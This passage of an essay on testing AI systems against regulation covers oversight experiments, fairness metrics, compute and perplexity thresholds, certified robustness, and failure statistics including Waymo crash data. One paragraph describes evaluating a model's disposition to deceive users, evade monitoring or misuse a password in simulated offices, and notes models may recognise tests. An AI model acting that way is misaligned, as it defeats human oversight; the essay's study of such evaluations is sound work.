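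The effectiveness of human oversight is easier to test than the AI Act's open-ended wording suggests. A laboratory could give radiologists 100 scans with the system's answers, make ten of the answers wrong, and count how many the radiologists correct. The home HIV test is a precedent, because its evaluation includes lay people reading results. The result would depend on the radiologists, the screen design and the workload as well as the AI, so the experiment can show that oversight works under those conditions. Radiologists who know they are in an experiment may be more alert than they would be after six months of nearly always finding the system right.

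Standards writers may be tempted to test whether an oversight feature exists, because that is easier than testing whether it works. Pouget and Zuhdi describe IEEE 7001, a standard that sets five measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. One requirement is a function that gives the user a brief and immediate explanation of what the system has just done. An inspector can easily confirm that the function exists, but it is much harder to establish whether the explanation helps anyone catch a mistake. The standard also does not link its levels to risk, so a provider cannot tell from it which level a product needs.

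A dangerous capability, such as breaking into a computer network, is easier to prove than to rule out. If a model breaks into a test network, it has the capability, at least for networks like that one. If it fails, it might have succeeded with a better prompt, extra software tools or more attempts. Bean and colleagues mention an evaluation in which repeated trials showed that models could do some tasks but rarely did. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will probably fail all ten attempts in a short test, but an attacker can make many more. A requirement can specify the tools, the number of attempts and the effort that testers must make, so that it is clear which conditions a failure applies to, but it cannot guarantee that nobody will find a better method.

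The hardest property on the list to measure is a disposition to misbehave, meaning a tendency to do things like deceive users or evade monitoring when a situation allows it. Testers can build a simulated office, leave a password within reach that the model has no permission to use, and count how often the model uses it. This can prove that a model misbehaves in some situations, and show whether a new version does so less often in the same ones. But nobody has a list of all the situations the model will face, so testers can't draw a fair sample of them. A low rate in 500 simulated offices may be weak evidence of how the model will behave in a real one, particularly if it can recognise a test.

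### Why group fairness metrics can conflict

The AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. Unequal treatment of groups is easy to express in numbers, and the Act requires providers to document accuracy for the relevant groups. But there are several reasonable metrics, and a system usually cannot satisfy them all.

Suppose a bank uses a learning system to refuse loans to people who are likely to default. There are 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In both groups, the system refuses 90 percent of those who would default and 10 percent of those who would repay.

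| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 50 |
| Would repay | 800 | 950 |
| Defaulters refused | 180 | 45 |
| Reliable applicants refused | 80 | 95 |
| All refusals | 260 (26%) | 140 (14%) |
| Share of refusals that are mistaken | 31% | 68% |

The system is fair in one sense, because a reliable applicant has the same 10 percent chance of refusal in either group. However, most refusals are mistaken in group B but not in group A. To bring the share of mistaken refusals in group B down to 31 percent while still catching 45 defaulters, the bank would have to refuse only 20 reliable applicants in that group. A reliable applicant's chance of refusal would then be about 2 percent in group B but still 10 percent in group A.

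Members of group A could also complain that the bank refuses them almost twice as often as members of group B. If the bank cut group A's refusals to 140 to match group B, it would have to lend to at least 40 more people who would default, even if it refused no one who would repay.

The conflict follows from simple algebra. Let *p* be the share of a group that would default, *s* the share of defaulters the bank refuses and *f* the share of reliable applicants it refuses. The share of refusals that are correct is then

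*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *s* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, this share must differ between the groups, unless the bank refuses no reliable applicants or catches no defaulters. A better system can make the gap smaller, but as long as it still refuses some reliable applicants, someone has to choose which metric should be equal.

The data are also incomplete, because a bank never finds out whether a person it refused would have repaid. Its records of right and wrong answers therefore come mainly from people it accepted. No retest can fill this gap the way a second method can settle a doubtful HIV result.

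A regulator could still choose one metric and set a threshold for it. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest, as an example, that a consistent 20 percent disparity in job evaluation scores between protected groups could require further investigation, with a much lower threshold for access to medical services. Using the threshold to trigger an investigation seems sensible, because a test can only measure the size of a disparity on a given metric. Whether the disparity is unlawful discrimination depends on its causes and justification, which a laboratory cannot measure.

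### Models without an intended purpose

Every metric discussed so far depends on what the system is used for. The melanoma detector's intended purpose determines which patients belong in the test, what counts as an error and how serious each error is. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, since the same language model may help one person write a wedding speech, another check a contract and a third repair a program.

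A laboratory could test all three tasks, but it would need to decide how much each one counts. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of contracts right and 95 percent of speeches, assuming a speech can be marked right or wrong. Its average is 82.5 percent if the two tasks count equally and 72.5 percent if contracts count for nine-tenths of the score. No fact about the model makes either weighting correct. A law firm would care only about the contracts, and it would want to know whether the errors were spelling mistakes or missing liability clauses.

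One solution is to test products built on the model instead. A company that turns the model into a service for checking contracts gives it a purpose, which defines the population of cases to test. This works for accuracy but misses harms that do not depend on the product, such as help with a cyberattack. A regulator can list such harms and test for each one, but then faces the difficulty of ruling out a capability again. A number that applies to any model and gives a rough idea of how much it can do would be useful. The two serious candidates are training compute and perplexity, both of which can be defined very precisely.

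### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the provider then has extra duties. Engineers estimate the total for a language model as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text, if the model uses all its weights on every token. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion, which is above it.

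Training compute can be measured almost as well as a current in milliamperes. The provider can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector could check it against hardware records. However, it is much less closely linked to harm than current is. A model trained with more compute can often do more, including more dangerous things, but the relationship changes as training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Du (2024) gives an older example in which LLaMA-13B could outperform GPT-3, which has 13 times as many weights, on a broad knowledge test despite using less compute, because it had more training text and better filtering.

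Over time, therefore, increasingly capable models fit under a fixed limit. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world. The Act's limit is ten times lower, so it may still cover many of them, but ranking models by compute clearly does not rank them by capability.

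### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability for every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. In general, perplexity is 2 raised to the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A lower score is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

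*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. It also gave OpenAI's own figures for the first time. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), log-perplexity on a set of the company's internal source code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. Pachocki argues that models soon reach the top of ordinary benchmarks, while perplexity has remained the same scale for years and its improvements have come with new abilities. Soon after OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76, its staff began to see solutions to long-open mathematical problems.

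Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a stated milestone. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be. Choosing one from the evidence so far would be difficult, because Pachocki expects important new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which ones, so nobody can say what harm a limit of 0.70 would prevent.

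Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it only covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as programming. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but 凤凰网 reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on the overall capability measure that Kaplan uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

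Kaplan also objects that developers could deliberately worsen the loss without making the model any weaker. Test requirements don't usually have this problem. A kettle maker can pass the leakage test only by reducing the current, which is the purpose of the standard. A developer who has to keep a model's perplexity above a limit wants a worse score, and may be able to get one without reducing the model's capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. An inspector would catch that trick, but subtler ones might be harder to find.

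The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen metric could therefore increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the main objection has good support. Pachocki concedes that reasoning methods greatly increase a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Perplexity alone would suggest almost no progress over that period.

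Ivanov estimated the effect from 19 reasoning models with public weights, released from January 2025 to July 2026. A simple linear model predicted each one's score on a general capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent). If the result held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a limit led developers to put all their effort into other methods.

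Some of the technical complaints about perplexity look easier to fix. Scores from different companies are not comparable because each company uses its own test data and divides text into tokens differently. Ivanov corrected for the differences in tokens and found that perplexities on web text, code and other material correlated strongly. A standard could make the measurement repeatable by prescribing this correction and a secret set of new texts, much as the HIV specification prescribes specimens, but perplexity would still be no better as a measure of harm.

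Perplexity is probably a better guide to capability than compute, because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods as well as the amount of compute used. But it is easier to manipulate, and developers only know the final figure after training. Kaplan would add measures of overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the harms people fear, but much harder to define and test than perplexity. Until someone works out how to do this, compute and perplexity are more useful for deciding which models need closer examination, as the AI Act already does with compute, than for deciding which are safe.

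## Robustness as a tolerance on inputs

Of the properties that a test of the finished system can measure, robustness is the most like an engineering tolerance. Mains voltage drifts during the day, so a kettle has to be safe over a range of voltages, not just at 230 volts. Similarly, a hospital wants an X-ray program to give the same diagnosis for different images of the same patient. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) notes that such images are never identical, because the patient turns slightly, the light changes or later processing adds noise.

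Leakage current rises with voltage, so a laboratory can test the kettle at one unfavourable voltage and skip the milder ones. With a neural network, passing a test on a heavily altered input doesn't show that it will handle milder alterations. It may give the right answer for a slightly altered image and for a heavily altered one, but a wrong answer for one in between.

### What local robustness means

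Most research concerns local robustness, which is robustness around one particular input. The definition in Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, amounts to this: a system *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if

for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the original input, such as a chest X-ray, which a computer stores as a long list of brightness values. The system's answer, "tumour" or "no tumour", is *f*(*x*), and *x′* is any altered version of the image. The double bars stand for the distance between the two images, and *ε* (epsilon) is the largest distance allowed. The formula means that no change of size *ε* or less alters the answer.

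Setting a tolerance requires choosing how to measure the distance. One common choice is the largest change to any single value. With brightness running from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to 8 steps at once. Another is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, calculated with brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a Euclidean distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8.

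That is a tight tolerance. A photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, typically enters a network as 150,528 values. Changing every value by a single step, which hardly anyone would notice, already gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.5.

### Trying disturbed inputs

The simplest check is to alter some images and see whether the network's answers change. A tester can add random noise or, for a harder test, use the network's gradients to search for a small change that causes a wrong answer. Finding one such change proves that the system is not robust at that image.

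A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, have 3,072 values. If each value may go up one step, down one step or stay the same, the number of possible versions of one image has 1,466 digits, which is too many to test one by one. Cohen and colleagues point out that a tester can say only that a specific attack found nothing, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked robust.

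### Bounding every output

Formal verification uses a program called a verifier to prove limits on the network's output for the whole region around the original image, instead of testing altered images one at a time.

Suppose two units in a network each pass on the brightness of the same pixel. The last step subtracts the second output from the first and adds 0.15, and a score above zero means "tumour". The outputs are equal, so the score is always 0.15. A simple verifier checking every brightness from 0.4 to 0.6 records only that each output lies in that range, not that the two are always equal. It therefore puts their difference between −0.2 and 0.2, and the score between −0.05 and 0.35. Because part of that range is below zero, the verifier cannot confirm that the result is always "tumour", and the check is inconclusive.

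The verifier can then split the problem in two. For brightness from 0.4 to 0.5, the same calculation puts the score between 0.05 and 0.25, and the other half gives the same limits. The score is positive in both halves, which proves that the answer is "tumour" throughout. The best verifiers work the same way, but they use tighter limits and split the problem many times.

Exact methods eventually give either a proof or a counterexample, though they become very slow on large networks. Conservative methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify an image that is robust.

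Developers can also build a network whose sensitivity to input changes is easy to bound. If the network's score never changes by more than *K* times the distance the input moves, an image with a score of 0.6 must move at least 0.6/*K* before its score reaches zero. Developers usually find a safe value for *K* by multiplying the limits for all the layers. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each give a *K* of 1,024, which shrinks the guaranteed distance to about 0.0006. Hu and colleagues therefore design every layer to have a limit of 1, so that *K* stays at 1 however deep the network is.

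### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the system to make it easier to certify. The smoothed system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the disturbances it protects against, so it masks them.

Cohen and colleagues proved how far the guarantee reaches. In its simplified form, the certified radius is

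*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The system draws the noise from a bell curve whose standard deviation, *σ* (sigma), sets the amount of noise. The probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer is *p*. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. 99 percent of the curve lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, about 1.16. At *p* = 0.9 it is 0.64, and at *p* = 0.5 it is zero.

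Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the answer changes soonest when the boundary between two answers is flat and lies directly across the image's path. If 99 percent of the cloud is on one side of that boundary, the cloud's centre is 2.33 standard deviations away from it. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the image has to move 1.16 before the vote is tied.

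Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the tester must estimate it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1 percent chance of error. Even if the network gives all 10,000 copies the same label, the tester can conclude only that *p* is at least about 0.9993, which caps the radius at about 1.6 when *σ* is 0.5. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise.

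The method works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. However, the guarantee covers the voting system, not the original network, so the provider has to sell the voting system, which is slower. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) made certification nearly ten times faster by calculating the effect of the noise from a local approximation of the network.

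### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 specifies

The standard explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. It calls the property discussed here stability. A stability criterion must define at least the inputs it covers, the possible outputs and the expected stability, and the attributes that describe the inputs must be clear. For example, a developer might require a network to answer "car" for every rotation of a car photograph by up to 5 degrees. To compare two networks accurately, the developer must use the same task, set of inputs and objective for both.

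A robustness claim that follows these rules is precise enough for another laboratory to check. But the clause on stability doesn't set how large a disturbance a system must tolerate, or what share of images must pass. It is like a leakage-current clause that specifies how to connect the ammeter but not how many milliamperes are allowed. As with accuracy, no single limit would suit every use, so standards for particular products would have to set the numbers.

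### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Verification researchers hold a yearly competition in which each case consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months.

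The 94 percent covers cases that researchers chose to suit a competition, often leaving out those that were too easy, so it is not a success rate for networks in general. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million weights, though some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. It solved 123 of 200 cases for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each. Language models are also transformers, and usually have billions of weights.

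Verifiers also produce incorrect results. The organisers recorded one for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. A false proof is normally detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. It may be better at them, but the designers of the set had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal a faulty verifier. A later competition may require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

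Rounding also causes difficulty. Many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds at every step, so a counterexample very close to the limit can appear on one machine but not on another. The organisers fix the software version and treat counterexamples that miss the output condition by no more than 0.0001 separately, much as an electrical laboratory keeps its supply voltage within a band.

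For whole collections of images, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and for which it also has a guarantee up to the stated distance. These are some recent results:

| Images | Distance and limit | Correct when undisturbed | Correct and certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 0.5 | 79% | 74% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
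| ImageNet | Euclidean, 1.0 | 79% | 64% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | largest change, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | largest change, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |

Smoothing gives the best ImageNet figures, which have risen quickly since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues reached 37 percent at a distance of 1.0. But Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so their figures could easily be off by several percentage points. Hu and colleagues report lower figures, but their guarantees do not depend on random sampling. Their ImageNet results come from a network with 2 billion weights, far larger than earlier networks of this kind.

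Training a network to tolerate larger disturbances can make it less accurate on undisturbed images. The last two rows are for networks of the same basic design, each trained for a different tolerance. The one trained for the wider tolerance gets 57 percent of undisturbed images right, compared with 84 percent for the other. A hospital would not want to lose that much accuracy for protection against disturbances it may never encounter.

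### What a proof leaves out

A regulator could already turn certified accuracy into a test requirement. For example, it might require a system to classify at least 60 percent of 5,000 specified images correctly, with a guarantee that holds for any change to an image up to a Euclidean distance of 1.0. This requirement would have a metric, a procedure and an acceptance limit, as the HIV specification does, but it would lack evidence that a system that passes does less harm.

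The guarantee covers only the images in the test. ISO/IEC 24029-2 states that local guarantees do not extend to other samples. If a laboratory certifies the X-ray program on 5,000 images, the guarantee does not cover the next patient's image. The laboratory can estimate how often the program will be robust for similar patients, but only statistically, without proof.

The distance is also a poor measure of the disturbances that people expect. If shifting an ImageNet photograph sideways by one pixel typically changes each value by 10 steps, the Euclidean distance between the two pictures is about 15. That is far outside any radius in the table, although the pictures look the same. Rain on the lens or a new camera would probably move the image even further.

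A small change to an input can also change the right answer. A change of 25 steps in 100 pixels, for example, might erase a faint spot on an X-ray, yet local robustness would require the system to keep giving the old answer. The standard treats sensitivity, how much the output varies when the inputs change, as a separate property to examine.

An answer can be guaranteed stable and still be wrong. The melanoma program that always answers "no" is robust at any distance. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the size of the region in which smoothing certifies the same wrong answer. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but it can be measured only on test images whose right answer is already known.

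### Why language has no agreed distance

We can compare two images by subtracting their pixel values, but it is not clear what to measure between two sentences. "Give the child one tablet" and "Give the child ten tablets" differ by two words, or by a few letters, and the second could kill. "A single pill is the right dose for a kid" shares hardly any words with the first sentence but gives the same advice. Any distance that counts changed words or letters therefore puts the dangerous sentence closer to the first than the harmless paraphrase.

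A developer can instead use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a sentence so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer can then calculate the distance between two sentences. But the distance a laboratory measures would depend on which model produced the lists, and that model is itself an untested learning system that can misjudge meaning.

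A chatbot's answers are also hard to compare. An image classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, so anyone can see whether two answers match. A chatbot may word its reply differently each time, so somebody has to judge whether two replies are equivalent.

One set of cases in the 2026 competition shows how far verification has progressed with language. Its designers took sentences from two collections, one of people asking a chatbot whether it is human and one of medical questions. They generated misspelled and reworded versions of each sentence, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The task was to prove that a small network gave the same classification everywhere in the box. According to Ladner and colleagues, the two best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases. They proved the property in 418 and found counterexamples in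 the other 662 (61 percent), although the designers had trained the networks to be robust in such boxes.

It is hard to say what either result means for a user. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers the rewordings the designers generated, but other rewordings may fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the networks, which have about 4,000 weights, and not the much larger model that produces the numbers.

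The designers suggest that verified networks could screen what people type before it reaches a larger system. Testers mostly have to rely on trying inputs to check the safeguards of a large language model as a whole, which has the same limitation as it does for images.

### How far proofs can be extended

A verification researcher could reply that most of these limits come from the choice of property, not from the idea of proof. If distances between pixels are a poor model of the world, researchers can describe the disturbance in other terms. In one set of competition cases, a second network placed in front of the classifier slants handwritten digits by varying amounts. The verifier must cover every slanted image that this network can produce from a given range of settings. Several tools settled all 72 cases. In principle, a network that generates rain could replace the one that slants digits.

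The proof would then cover only the kinds of rain that the generator can produce. If real drops blur a road sign in some other way, the guarantee does not apply, and only tests with real rain could reveal the gap. Tools can also usually verify robustness to realistic disturbances only when the disturbances are tiny. In another set of 100 cases, in which a camera in a room moves slightly, the best tools settled 99. But the movements were of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a robot's camera would move if somebody closed a door.

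The reply is more convincing where each input has a physical meaning. The competition's oldest cases concern small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify the right advice for whole ranges of situations instead of around individual examples. Three tools settled all 186 of these cases.

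Other cases include a model of the machine that a network controls. The verifier has to prove that the machine stays within its safety limits, and that once it is safe it never leaves the safe region. This is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know than whether an image label stays the same. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. But the machines were simple enough to describe with two to six numbers, and the proofs hold only if the model of the machine is accurate. If a real motor responds more slowly than the modelled one, the machine can still leave the safe region.

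## How many trials an acceptance limit needs

Proofs cover so little of what learning systems do that most test requirements for them have to count failures. Such a requirement must specify a number of trials as well as an acceptance limit. A chatbot that gives an unacceptable answer to one question in ten has a 59 percent chance of getting through a five-question test without a mistake.

### What a clean record proves

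Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees a clean record can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a record unlikely. The usual threshold for "unlikely" is 5 percent, so the highest value the tester cannot rule out is the one for which

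(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails no more than about 1 percent of the time. After 3,000, that upper bound falls to 0.1 percent. The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 such tests would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that this system's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the tester knew about the system beforehand.

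Each failure raises the bound, to about 4.7/*n* after one, 6.3/*n* after two and 7.8/*n* after three. To show a failure rate of at most 1 percent, a tester needs 300 trials if none fails but about 470 if one does.

The HIV specification requires a test to detect 500 out of 500 positive specimens. If those specimens were a random sample of infections, a perfect score would show that the test misses no more than 0.6 percent of infections. The requirement is effective at excluding bad tests, because one that misses 1 percent of infections has less than a 1 percent chance of a perfect score. But a test that misses only 1 infection in 1,000 would still fail about 39 percent of the time, so a manufacturer needs a product considerably better than the 0.6 percent limit to be confident of passing.

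### One failure in a billion hours

The strictest target in IEC 61508, one dangerous failure in a billion hours, can still leave a substantial risk across a fleet. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that with the same target for a critical aircraft system, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. That figure covers only one critical system per aircraft, and each aircraft has many.

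By the 3/*n* rule, a test to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the average wait for one failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. It is 1.1 million years when testing one copy, 11,415 years with 100 copies and 114 years with 10,000.

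Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different route. They start with a tester who has no opinion about the system and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. A tester who wants even odds of another billion failure-free hours must therefore first see a billion. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million is only 0.1 percent. A tester can be more confident only with other good reasons to trust the system from the start, and Littlewood and Strigini find those hard to obtain for software. Even if a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, for example, the same kind of calculation gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance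 of falling short.

Engineers have tried several shortcuts, one of which is to run inputs faster than they would arrive in use, where that is possible. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But somebody also has to establish the right answer for every input. This limits the benefit for a program that reads X-rays, even though it handles one case at a time, because no hospital has a billion X-rays with reliable diagnoses.

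Another shortcut is to correct each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units as total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. The program became less than four times as reliable for almost 12 times the testing. The most frequent faults tend to be found and corrected first, which leaves the rare ones.

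Engineers can also ask three teams to write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested whether failures are independent, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Neural networks trained on similar data probably share difficult inputs too.

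According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the *functional safety* standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, but another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ten copies that run for a year without a failure support a claim of about one failure in 29,000 hours. That would be useful for many products, but the strictest target requires a failure rate more than 30,000 times lower.

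### Road deaths

Cars are a more hopeful case, because people drive so much that even rare events add up. In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. Their main results, all at 95 percent confidence, are these:

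| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles also come from the 3/*n* rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. The figure in the last row leaves a 20 percent chance that the test will miss a real improvement. Accepting a 50 percent chance would reduce it to 5 billion miles.

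*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like this one use the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters little for a 20 percent improvement, because the fleet would have about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, enough for the bell curve to be reasonably accurate. It matters more if the cars are much safer than people. If they cause 80 percent fewer deaths, they would cause 1.1 on average over 500 million miles, compared with 5.5 for human drivers. They would have about a 70 percent chance of causing no more than one death. Even with one death, the upper bound (4.7) would be below the human figure, so a very large improvement is much easier to prove than a modest one.

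Counting miles from zero also ignores what engineers knew about a car before it went on the road. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, thinks it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to earlier confidence, since nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. But the contributor also complains that people still claim high levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

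### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has enough miles to settle some of these questions. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
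|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The counts follow from the published percentages and differences. Three serious crashes are compatible with a true average of up to 7.8, which is still only 13 percent of the human figure. So chance cannot explain the difference, although the comparison depends on a fair estimate of the human rate.

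Results for single cities show how much the number of miles matters. Waymo reports no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or the Atlanta area, so its charts show a 100 percent reduction in each:

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | less than 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
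| Atlanta area | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

The Los Angeles result is strong evidence, but the Atlanta result could easily be luck. A record of no crashes reaches 95 percent confidence once human drivers would be expected to have had three crashes over the same distance.

An independent analysis also favours the cars, though by a smaller margin for less severe crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examines crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The difference in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to remove hundreds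 of duplicate records and judge the severity of each crash themselves. They could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

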